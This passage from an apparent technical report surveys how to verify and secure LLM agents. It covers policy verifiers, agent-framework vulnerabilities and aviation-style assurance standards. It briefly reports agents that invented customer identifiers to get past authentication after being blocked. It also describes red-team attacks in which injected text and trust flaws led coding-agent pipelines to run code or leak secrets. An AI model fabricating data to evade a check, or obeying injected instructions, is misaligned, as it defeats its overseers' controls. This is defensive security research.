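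On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, average attack success without a defence ranged from 50% to 64% across four models. VeriGuard reduced it to 0%, but so did a simpler guardrail in which a language model judged each action without verified code. VeriGuard had higher task success, averaging 57% to 85%, compared with 40% to 68% for the guardrail. In a test that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success had already reached 0% before formal verification was added. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proof improved security, although a proof could still matter for inputs the benchmark doesn't contain.

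Another experiment shows why the function must be able to block tool calls. When VeriGuard only notified the agent of a violation and prompted it to make a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Blocking the offending tool call as well returned the success rate to 0%.

### AgentProof: every path through a workflow

If developers set an agent's possible steps in advance, a checker can examine the order of those steps before the agent runs. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. The tool extracts a graph whose nodes are model calls, tools, routers and human approvals, and whose edges are the permitted moves between them. The model may choose which edge to follow, so the checker follows all of them.

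Some checks need only the graph. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The checker reports the dead end and the path leading to it. A test would reveal the dead end only if it included an ordinary email.

Rules about order require model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible states. Suppose the firm wants a review after each payment before the agent pays again:

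1. The tool turns the rule into a small machine with three states: idle, waiting for review, and violated.
2. A payment moves the machine from idle to waiting, and a review moves it back. A payment while it is waiting moves it to violated.
3. The checker explores every reachable pair of a graph node and a machine state.
4. If it reaches a pair with the violated state, it reports the path. If it doesn't, no path through the graph breaks the rule.

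The search is small because the number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of machine states. The largest search in the study covered 24 pairs, and the graph-only checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes.

Xavier and colleagues ran the tool on 18 workflows they had written. Five had structural defects and ten lacked a human approval step. Because the researchers had built faults into the set, these counts show that the tool can find such faults, but not how common they are. The guarantee also holds only if the extracted graph is accurate. In LangGraph, the tool recognises a human approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss one called "manager_review". It must also recheck the graph if the agent changes its own workflow during a run.

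The method offers little for the twelve-line loop. The loop's graph would have one model node and one tool node joined in a cycle, so any tool call could follow any other, and the gate would have to enforce rules about order at run time.

### The evidence on what verification costs

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found the same trade-off across the field. Checks before a run can cover every path but need a fixed workflow, while run-time monitors can handle plans the model makes during the run but judge only one step or a few at a time. No study in the review combined full coverage with open-ended plans.

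The survey also graded the evidence for nine main claims, using a scale from medical research. Two were rated "Moderate" and seven "Very Low", the lowest rating, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. One of the seven is the "verifier tax", the claim that blocking unsafe actions leaves few tasks completed both safely and correctly. Its figures come from a single study, in which Sah and colleagues tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. A monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented customer identifiers to get past authentication, and the monitor blocked those attempts too.

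Nobody has replicated these figures, and other results point the other way. Dantas and colleagues cite Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one and raised GPT-5's task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The compiled NOMOS gate also led to more completed airline tasks. The effect on task success therefore seems to depend heavily on what the agent can do after a refusal. An accounts agent that can ask the user about an unregistered supplier may still finish the job, but one that is told only "refused" may keep trying other account numbers.

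One person selected the survey's studies, and when three of the researchers later repeated the search, they found ten eligible papers that the original search had missed.

### When the proof holds and the rule is wrong

A proof can show that code follows a written rule, but the rule may not match what people wanted. This mismatch is called the specification gap. For example, one of Xavier and colleagues' sample policies is supposed to ensure that deployments of new software have approval. In their policy language, however, the rule means that each deployment must be followed by an approval before the next deployment. A workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards would satisfy it.

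Tether's labels have a similar gap, because the published policy initially labels a file Public if it matches no labelling rule. If no rule covers the payroll spreadsheet, the agent may upload it to an outside host without violating the theorem that Secret data stays on local machines.

Language models can write rules faster than people, but the results need checking. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Current models may do much better, and planning problems are not security rules. Still, a verifier would accept many of the wrong translations because they are well formed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's guarantee depends on the user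 confirming that the generated conditions match the user's intent.

Proving short statements about long policies makes that review easier. A person who wants to know whether Tether's policy protects secrets can read seven invariants instead of working out how 24 rules interact. But the invariants need review too, and it helps to check what a policy allows as well as what it forbids. For the accounts agent, the firm could prove that the gate refuses unregistered accounts and test that it allows payments to ten real suppliers. Replaying old runs can reveal a rule that blocks legitimate work, which is how NOMOS's developers caught their inverted telecom rule. Replay would not reveal that a registered account belongs to a fraudster, because the old runs would show the firm paying that account without objection.

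## Vulnerabilities found in agent frameworks and applications

A proof or a policy protects an agent only if attackers can't get around it through a flaw elsewhere in the harness. Security advisories are the best public record of such flaws. Many include a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the CVSS standard. The flaws published for agents include common programming errors that a model's output can trigger, trust decisions that are safe separately but not together, and unsafe configuration.

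### Early studies of remote code execution

Early research concentrated on remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine. One early study produced LLMSmith, which *LLM in the Middle* (2025) describes as a static analyser that scans the source code of language-model systems for this flaw. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that the study found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution, and that 17 of the 51 applications tested were also vulnerable. Attackers could reach the flaws through prompt injection. In a typical case from the period, LangChain's CVE-2023-29374, a component for solving mathematical problems executed code that the model had written.

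Later studies are larger, and they distinguish flaws that can be exploited only through the model from other flaws in AI software. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components. Five security researchers checked whether an attacker had to go through the model to exploit each one, which was true of only 41. In 20 of the 41, the software executed code or an expression that the model had written, so the early pattern is still the most common. In 7 it ran a database query from the model, and in another 7 the model chose a harmful tool or argument. The other 7 involved displaying or parsing the model's output.

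Just over half of the 41 flaws (51.2%) were critical, the highest severity level. This share is larger than for other flaws in AI software, but the paper reports the gap as 15.5 percentage points in its abstract and 28.8 in its results section. The sample is also small, so the exact share is uncertain.

### Familiar flaws reached through model output

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language-model components. They found no evidence of new kinds of coding weakness. The most common kinds were:

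- Code injection (24 advisories), in which the program runs untrusted text as code.
- Command injection (22 under one standard label and 19 under a narrower one), in which untrusted text becomes part of an operating-system command.
- Unsafe deserialisation (22), in which the program rebuilds objects from saved data without checking that the data is safe.
- Cross-site scripting (19), in which a web page runs code that an attacker has inserted.
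- Path traversal (18), in which a file name leads outside the folder it should stay in.

About a fifth of the advisories were critical, and about a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

The advisory GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf describes software that passes the arguments of a tool call, which an attacker's text can influence, to a function that runs commands. Shifat and colleagues found the same flaw in a second server that provides tools to agents. Taint analysis that treats every tool parameter as untrusted, as Agent Audit does, is well suited to this flaw because the whole path from parameter to command lies inside the tool. Path traversal is often even easier to find, since an attacker may not need the model. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2024-7034, a flaw in Open WebUI that an attacker could reach through ordinary requests to the program.

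A flaw in langchain-core, the base library of LangChain, was much harder to find. LangChain saves some of its objects as text, marked with a reserved key, to rebuild later. According to GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the saving functions did not distinguish ordinary data containing this key from saved objects, so LangChain treated such data as one of its own objects when loading it. An attacker could use this to obtain secrets such as passwords from the program's environment, or to create certain objects with side effects. The advisory lists 12 affected uses, and the most common route was through fields of the model's reply. MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), the official record for CVE-2025-68664, gives the flaw a critical score of 9.3.

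A gate on tool calls would not have stopped this attack, because the harness may save and reload a reply to stream it to the user or keep a log without making any tool call. The code that saves and loads replies therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, even though it performs no action for the user.

Cyata (2025), a security company, published the finder's account of the flaw. He read the loading code by hand, working backwards from the operations that could do damage. The flaw was a missing step in the saving code, which he had not examined at first. It had gone unnoticed for two and a half years in a heavily scrutinised library. He reported it on 4 December 2025, and the advisory and patched versions were public by 23 December. The fix added the missing step and turned off the automatic loading of secrets, which had been on by default.

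Manual review found the LangChain flaw, but only long after release. A property-based test could have found it earlier by checking that any data comes back unchanged after the library saves and reloads it. The generated inputs would have had to include the reserved key, because random text would almost never contain it in the right form. Static analysis could also have reported a path from the model's reply to the loading function, though probably among many harmless ones. LangChain's JavaScript version contained the same mistake.

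At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of Check Point presented eleven vulnerabilities in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (Vaughan, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). Their talk, "No Tools Required", was based on a year of research.

Ma and colleagues also tested how well 20 combinations of coding agent and model could repair the flaws. The success rate was 10.8% lower on the AI-related flaws than on conventional ones. Sixteen combinations repaired none of the flaws in at least one category, but some categories had only four to seven cases. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, which means many of them left the flaw open or broke something that had worked.

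### Trust decisions in build pipelines

A build pipeline runs automatic jobs that test and package software whenever somebody proposes a change or reports a problem. Some projects now run coding agents in these pipelines to sort reports and review changes. Anyone can file a report on a public project, so outsiders can write text that the agent will read, and the agent's job may hold the project's credentials.

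In July 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security disclosed attacks on the default configurations of pipelines that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran on their own projects. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports his explanation that the harness approves a command because it only reads data, and a later step publishes the output by default. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they can publish a secret.

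The accounts agent could have the same problem. Suppose the firm runs it whenever an invoice arrives, and a script emails the agent's final reply to the supplier as a confirmation. The gate allows the agent to read any invoice, since reading moves no money. A malicious invoice could then get the agent to include another supplier's prices in its reply without violating P.

Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, describes what went wrong at each company:

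- **Anthropic.** Meged found three flaws in turn in the Claude Code pipeline, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. The first allowed arbitrary code execution despite 23 checks on commands, because the checks and the program that ran the command interpreted an argument differently. The later two leaked secrets through operations that the harness approved automatically.
- **Google.** Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but those commands could still reach them in the parent process.
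- **OpenAI.** Two stages of a Codex pipeline shared a folder. The first stage could write to the project's instruction file, and the second, which had more privileges, treated the file as trusted.

The flaws in Google's Gemini CLI received the maximum severity score of 10.0 in GitHub's advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which gives Google's own account of two causes. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically trusted the configuration files in its working folder, even if an outsider had supplied them. In the mode that approves actions automatically, it also ignored the detailed part of the user's allowlist, so a rule that permitted one shell command permitted all of them. Version 0.39.1 fixed both problems. The advisory limits the impact to uses without a user present, so the score does not describe the risk to somebody working interactively.

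A simple test could have caught the ignored allowlist by setting a strict list, turning on automatic approval and having a mocked model request a forbidden command. Testing every safeguard in every mode is tedious, but each test takes little effort. A test of the folder-trust behaviour would have passed, because the program was doing what its developers intended. To find that flaw, a reviewer would have had to ask who could write to the folder.

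The handoffs between stages are harder to check with any of the methods. Unit tests examine each decision separately, and an ordinary static analyser can't follow data that one job writes to a file and another later reads. Information-flow labels like Tether's would help if they stayed attached to data as it passed between jobs and into the publishing step. Tether also evaluates a command by the system calls it makes, which avoids disagreements about how to interpret the command's text. Meged traces by hand every output or file the agent can influence and looks for any later stage that uses it with different privileges.

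Research on these defences is similarly divided. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews 39 papers and finds a gap between evaluations of isolation and those of access control. Meged's findings suggest that studies should also test the two together.

### Configuration

An agent with correct code can still be unsafe because of how it was deployed. NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, assessed agents over six months. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists the four failures that recurred across frameworks. The table gives its main recommendations and a simple check that a team could run before release.

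| Failure | Recommended control | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| No access control on the agent | Restrict the agent to authorised users, and give it no more permissions than the person using it has | Send a request from an account that should have no access |
| Tools that allow arbitrary code execution | Avoid command-line tools, or allow only a few commands in an isolated environment | List every program the agent can run and every place it can write |
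| No limits on outgoing network connections | Refuse all connections except those to a short list of addresses | Try to reach an unlisted address from inside the sandbox |
| Secrets exposed in plain text | Keep secrets in a separate manager, and issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions | Search the agent's files and environment for credentials |

Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. Removing the command-line tool did not always prevent code execution, because an agent that can write files may be able to change a file that another program later runs. Limits on network connections made attacks slower and less reliable, but the team could still often get an agent to reveal its secrets in the chat, so the agent should not have access to secrets.

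The most common protection the team encountered was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. Attackers could reliably defeat both. A judge tends to approve routine development commands, such as installing a package or running tests, but an attacker who controls the package or the tests can run any code this way.

Static analysis of the orchestration code would miss most of these failures because the code may be correct. Agent Audit is a partial exception, since it also reads configuration files and searches for exposed credentials. A formal proof would not detect them either, because it relies on assumptions about the deployment without checking them. The proof of P assumes that only the accounts agent's loop can make the bank pay, which is false if the bank password is stored in plain text on a machine where the agent has a shell.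 Testing the deployed system is the most direct way to check such assumptions.

NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it assessed or how often each failure occurred, so the list doesn't show which failure is most common. Most of the agents it encountered were connected to chat services. The sandboxes it recommends include its own, but its general advice doesn't depend on that product.

### Whether repeated patches are enough

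Anthropic's three rounds of patches could be normal hardening. Each one closed the hole that Meged had reported, and he told Help Net Security that the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. The consequences also became less severe, as the first flaw let an attacker run code and the last let one leak data. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, calls the findings as a whole "critical", but the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE's entry for the last Claude Code flaw, *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), rates it medium.

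Meged thinks the problem is architectural. He says each patch showed him where the boundary had moved, and so where to look next. The channel he used in the last round had survived all the earlier fixes, and he found the same pattern at three companies. He argues that paying a bounty for each bypass suggests the problem is closed when the underlying exposure remains. His company sells automated penetration testing and so benefits from concern about agents, but Google's response gives his view some support, because Google changed its rules for trusting folders instead of blocking only the attack he had shown.

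Claude Code's harness keeps a list of trusted websites that the agent may fetch without asking, and two flaws in this feature show what patches can and can't fix. GitHub's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), published in February with a severity score of 7.1, describes a faulty check that could accept an attacker's site as a trusted one. A correct comparison fixes that error permanently, and a unit test can confirm the fix. In the second flaw, published in June, the harness correctly identified the site as Hugging Face, but it had approved every page there, and anyone can publish files on Hugging Face. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists version 2.1.163 as the fix for the second flaw.

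The June flaw came from the definition of "trusted", and patching one website does not rule out a similar mistake with another. Meged recommends checking trust again when a later component uses the data, instead of relying on the earlier approval. OpenAI made a structural change by separating its pipeline stages into isolated jobs. If a job that reads outsiders' text holds no secrets, a channel the developers overlooked can leak much less.

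Developers and security researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI keep trusting a project folder once the user has approved it, even if its contents change. Mindgard, a security company, considers this dangerous, but says the developers have confirmed that it is intended. They are unlikely to patch it while they hold that view. Asking users to approve the folder again after every change would add to the prompts they already approve with little attention.

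Structural fixes also have drawbacks. Google warned that its new rules would break some existing pipelines and might make others fail silently. Its advisory tells operators to set a variable that marks the folder as trusted, but those with untrusted inputs must harden their pipeline first. An operator with untrusted inputs who sets the variable without hardening the pipeline would be exposed again, this time through a configuration error.

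## How safety-critical standards treat components that cannot be verified

Patches and isolated pipeline stages limit the damage a misled model can do, but they don't make the model easier to check. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices also sometimes depend on parts whose behaviour they can't fully verify, and regulators want evidence that the finished product is safe. Standards in these industries offer several ways to handle such parts.

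### DO-178C and the severity of failure

DO-178C is the main standard for software on commercial aircraft. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate ‘78*, notes that complying with the previous edition was the primary route to regulatory approval for about two decades, and that regulators recognised the current edition in 2013. Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The severity of that failure sets the software's level, and the level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developers must meet. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, gives these counts:

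| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Much of the work is tracing. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that developers must connect every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. In the accounts agent, the line that checks the supplier register traces to P. If a line traces to no requirement, either a requirement is missing or the line does not belong in the program.

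Developers check the tracing by measuring structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code the tests written from the requirements execute. At Level C the tests must execute every statement, and at Level B they must also take every branch both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the accounts gate allows a payment if the account is on the register and the amount is at most €5,000. Three tests are enough: one that meets both conditions, one with only the account wrong, and one with only the amount wrong. If somebody had added a line that always approves account 4711, none of these tests would execute its approving branch, and the developers would have to explain why the line was there.

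The standard's benefits are hard to measure. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether such standards "work", or even what it would mean for them to work.

### Why a neural network leaves nothing to trace

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that nobody can map particular weights to particular functions, so developers cannot meet the traceability objectives. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) project report that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic."

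Structural coverage fails differently, because it is too easy to achieve. The code that runs a network is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input executed all of it. The same problem affects the accounts agent's twelve-line loop. One run with an allowed call, a refused call and a final message executes every line but reveals almost nothing about which invoices the model will choose to pay.

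Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a neural network could meet every objective at Level D. They treat the trained network as a detailed design, which developers don't have to trace or verify at that level, and test it against ordinary written requirements. The network must stop learning before it goes into service. So under the existing rules, an untraceable component can qualify by itself only for functions whose failure would have minor effects.

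### Three billion hours

Aviation authorities expect the most severe failures to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* bound, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous operation. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 34 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that flight software cannot feasibly be tested for long enough to measure its reliability. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, and software that exactly meets it will run for 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. They also considered fixing bugs as tests reveal them and predicting reliability from the trend. For one experimental program, the trend reached the target after 23 fixes,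 but testers would have needed about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

They make an exception for systems that rarely receive input but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could reach the same target in 16 days. Agents are closer to this case than autopilots are. To show that the accounts agent makes a bad payment in fewer than one task in a million, the firm needs about 3 million runs without a bad payment. Those runs would cost about \$90,000 at roughly 3 cents each, the cost of Bhardwaj's experimental runs, or \$15 million at \$5 each, his estimate for a production run.

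Judging the results would take far more time. If a person needs five minutes to decide whether a run paid the right bills, reviewing 3 million runs would take 250,000 hours.

### Confining and monitoring the component

Engineers can leave a component unverified and limit what it can do. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in their paper *ASTM F3269*, trace this idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. A complicated, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, thoroughly checked one takes over if something goes wrong. Sha described this in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". The standards body ASTM adopted the method in its drone standard, F3269, under the name run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents it as an alternative for functions that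 can't produce the evidence DO-178 requires.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe the design from a late draft of that edition:

1. An input manager checks incoming data before any trusted part uses it.
2. The unverified component, which the standard calls the complex function, proposes an action.
3. A safety monitor compares the action, or the behaviour of the whole aircraft, with limits set in advance.
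4. If the monitor detects a violation, a switch disconnects the complex function and hands control to a recovery function that keeps the aircraft safe.

In the accounts agent, the model is the complex function, and the permission gate is both the monitor and the switch. The recovery function leaves the bill unpaid and notifies a person. The register is treated as trusted data, but the invoice is not.

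The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. A four-line gate can feasibly meet this requirement. A gate that relies on a language model's judgement would fail it at any level above D, because it would have the same traceability problem as the component it monitors.

Designers must also show that, wherever the complex function operates, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can respond. Where there is a gap, they must close it or forbid operation. The original accounts gate has such a gap because it does not check the amount. The firm would have to check amounts against something it trusts, such as purchase orders, or send invoices without a purchase order to a person.

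Timing is easier for the accounts gate than for a flight monitor, which must react while the aircraft still has room to recover. A tool call can wait for the gate's decision. But a refusal halfway through a task can leave the accounts inconsistent, for example if the agent has paid an invoice and the gate then blocks the call that records the payment. The firm could avoid this by combining payment and recording in one tool. Nagarajan and colleagues also warn of rapid switching between the complex function and the recovery function. An agent that responds to each refusal by guessing another account number behaves similarly, so the harness should stop the run after a few refusals.

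The monitor does not have to inspect the complex function. The German Aerospace Center's design for a cargo drone uses a geofence, a boundary on the map. If the drone crosses it, the system ends the flight before the drone reaches a populated area, regardless of what the software is doing. A daily payment limit at the bank would protect the accounts firm in the same way, even if the agent had a shell.

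According to ASTM, run-time assurance also lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. The proof of P has the same advantage because it holds for any model. However, a new model may propose bad payments more often, which matters if the gate sometimes fails to block them.

### Software of unknown provenance

Medical-device manufacturers often use software they did not write, such as an operating system or a database. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, calls it software of unknown provenance. The term covers products developed for general use and older code without adequate development records. Where a failure could cause injury, the manufacturer must document what the device needs the software to do and what the software needs to run. It must also record the exact version, review the supplier's published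 list of known faults, and assess the effects of any update.

A language model from an outside company fits the definition well. The firm could pin the model version, write down the tasks it relies on the model for, and rerun its tests before accepting an update. If the provider changes the model without notice, as in Bhardwaj's example of the support agent, the firm can't test the new version first. The review of known faults is also less useful for a model. A database supplier can list the queries that return wrong results, but a model's maker can give only general warnings and error rates, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will cause errors.

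This method produces records, and it limits the harm only when the manufacturer acts on them, usually by adding a separate safeguard.

### Splitting a requirement between independent parts

ISO 26262, the standard for safety-related electronics in cars, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. It lets engineers split a requirement between two parts of the design. A grade D requirement can become two grade B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and one that calls only for normal quality management. Each part with a graded requirement must satisfy the original requirement on its own, and engineers must show that a single cause is unlikely to make both parts fail.

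No accepted method exists for developing a language model to grade B, so only the last split suits an agent. The gate would carry all of grade D and the model none of it, as in run-time assurance.

The benefit of a second part depends on how the failures coincide. For a model with a checker behind it,

P(bad payment goes through) = P(model proposes it) × P(checker misses it, given that the model proposed it)

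Suppose the model proposes a bad payment once in 100 tasks, and in tests on other bad payments, the gate misses one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the gate misses the model's bad payments at the same rate, and a bad payment goes through once in a million tasks.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the model's bad proposals goes to a fraudster whose account is already on the register. The gate misses all of these, because the false entry that deceives the model also satisfies the gate, and the overall miss rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. If the checker is a model similar to the first, it may misread the same invoices, and its assumed miss rate in the table is one bad payment in 10.

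| Checker | Bad proposals missed | Bad payments that go through | At 10,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with independent failures | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 tasks | One in 100 years |
| Gate with a few fraudsters on the register | 11 in 10,000 | 11 in 1,000,000 tasks | One in 9 years |
| Similar model | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 tasks | Ten a year |

The rate for the similar model is an assumption, but in Anthropic's study, the classifier for Claude Code missed a comparable share of the planted dangerous commands.

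Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions, each written by different programmers, on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers can make similar mistakes on the same difficult cases.

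Butler and Finelli also calculated how much the assumption of independent failures matters. In their example, three versions of a program are each wrong once in a million executions and vote on an output every second. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Testing may not reveal the difference, because joint failures could be a thousand times more frequent than they would be under independence and still not occur in 100 years.

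The firm has the same difficulty in confirming its gate's miss rate. By the 3/*n* bound, the gate must refuse about 30,000 bad proposals without a miss, and the model takes about 3 million tasks to produce that many. Planting bad proposals takes much less work, but it tests the gate only on mistakes the tester thought of. For payments to unregistered accounts, the firm can rely on the proof of P instead, which leaves the register and the rest of the trusted computing base as the main sources of error.

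### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, requires developers to produce one that supports each claim with arguments and evidence and addresses a long list of hazards. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. An independent assessor reviews the case, and the developers must track measurements in service that would show if a claim had stopped being true.

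DO-178C's checklist rests on a similar argument, which the standard leaves implicit. Holloway's project set out to write that argument down as an explicit case, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published the result in 2018.

A case for P would claim that no payment reaches an account outside the register, and rest on several smaller claims:

- Every payment passes through the gate. The evidence is that only the payment service holds the bank credentials, and that attempts to reach the bank from the agent's machine fail.
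- The gate refuses unregistered accounts. The evidence is the proof, plus tests of the running system.
- The register contains only real suppliers. The evidence is a rule that two people approve each new entry.
- These claims remain true in service. Each month, the firm compares the bank's own record of payments with the register.

The comparison with the bank's records could reveal a payment that bypassed the gate, which no amount of testing of the gate would show.

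This flexibility suits new technology, but it also lets developers argue for the conclusion they want. The UK's official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, in which 14 people died, found that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors and had missed the dangers that caused the onboard fire. The quality of a safety case depends on the people who try to find fault with it.

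### Machine-learning guidance in 2026

Aviation still has no finished standard for machine learning. EASA published its first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA left generative AI, which includes language models, for a later extension. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent.

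The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are drafting it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft due by 31 December 2026, with supporting papers, including one on reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027.

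ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to safety-related systems that use AI in production road vehicles (ISO, 2024). It concentrates on machine learning in general and describes properties that developers can use in a safety argument. It gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, so a carmaker whose engineers write code with an agent would have to find that guidance elsewhere.

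### What an agent's task must supply

Confinement works only if the task has a property that a program can check before the action takes effect, a safe state to fall back to, and a bounded domain in which designers can establish that both are always available. In a 2026 paper, EASA similarly asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within its "declared operational domain".

Agent tasks differ widely in these respects:

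| Task | Checkable property | Safe fallback | Bounded domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices through typed tools | Account, and amount if there is a purchase order | Leave the bill unpaid and ask | Yes |
| Giving refunds under a written policy | Most clauses of the policy | Pass the customer to staff | Yes |
| Fixing a bug on a separate copy of the code | Files changed and tests passed, but not whether the fix is right | Discard the copy | Yes, if a sandbox blocks the network |
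| Answering email from strangers | Recipient, but not whether the contents are true or confidential | Save a draft | No |
| Repairing a live server during an outage | Some commands | None, since doing nothing prolongs the outage | No |

Most office work has a safe fallback because an agent that stops usually causes only delay, whereas an autopilot that stops needs another pilot to take over. A fallback that relies on a person becomes weaker if the gate refuses too often, just as permission prompts do when they appear too often.

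Developers can often change the task to supply a missing feature. For example, they could limit the server agent to restarting services on a fixed list and keep an engineer on call to take over. The agent would then be useful in fewer outages, and the engineer would have to handle the unfamiliar ones.

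## Agents that act by writing and running programs

A fixed list of permitted actions makes an agent easier to check, but developers increasingly let the model write a program, which the harness then runs. The program can call tools, repeat steps and choose between them. Researchers call this code-as-action. Asked to pay the July invoices, the model in the accounts agent might write:

```
for number in range(701, 711):
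    text = read_invoice(number)
    if "disputed" not in text:
        account, amount = parse(text)
        pay_supplier(account, amount)
print("July invoices processed")
```

Earlier in the same script, the model would define `parse`, which picks out the account number and the amount. In the twelve-line loop, the model has to read all ten invoices and copy the details of each into a tool call. With the script, it writes one reply and gets back only the last line as text.

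### From CodeAct to commercial products

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed this method under the name CodeAct. Others had already used generated code to control robots and game characters. CodeAct used Python for every action and returned the output or error message to the model, which could then correct its next script. One reason to expect this to work was that models had been trained on a great deal of code. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, code gave the highest success rate for 12 of 17 models. The strongest model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with the better of two other formats. Most of the open models solved almost none of the tasks in any format.

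Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare now offer versions of the idea. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes these steps:

1. The model writes a Python script, which runs in a sandboxed container.
2. When the script calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses, and the harness receives a tool call labelled with the script it came from.
3. The harness runs the tool and sends back the result.
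4. The result goes to the script and not to the model, and the script continues.
5. When the script ends, the model receives its final output.

Cloudflare's version gives the model two tools, one to search the description of the company's API and one to run JavaScript that calls the API. According to Carey's *Code Mode*, these tools take up about 1,000 tokens, while defining a separate tool for each of the API's more than 2,500 operations would take 1.17 million.

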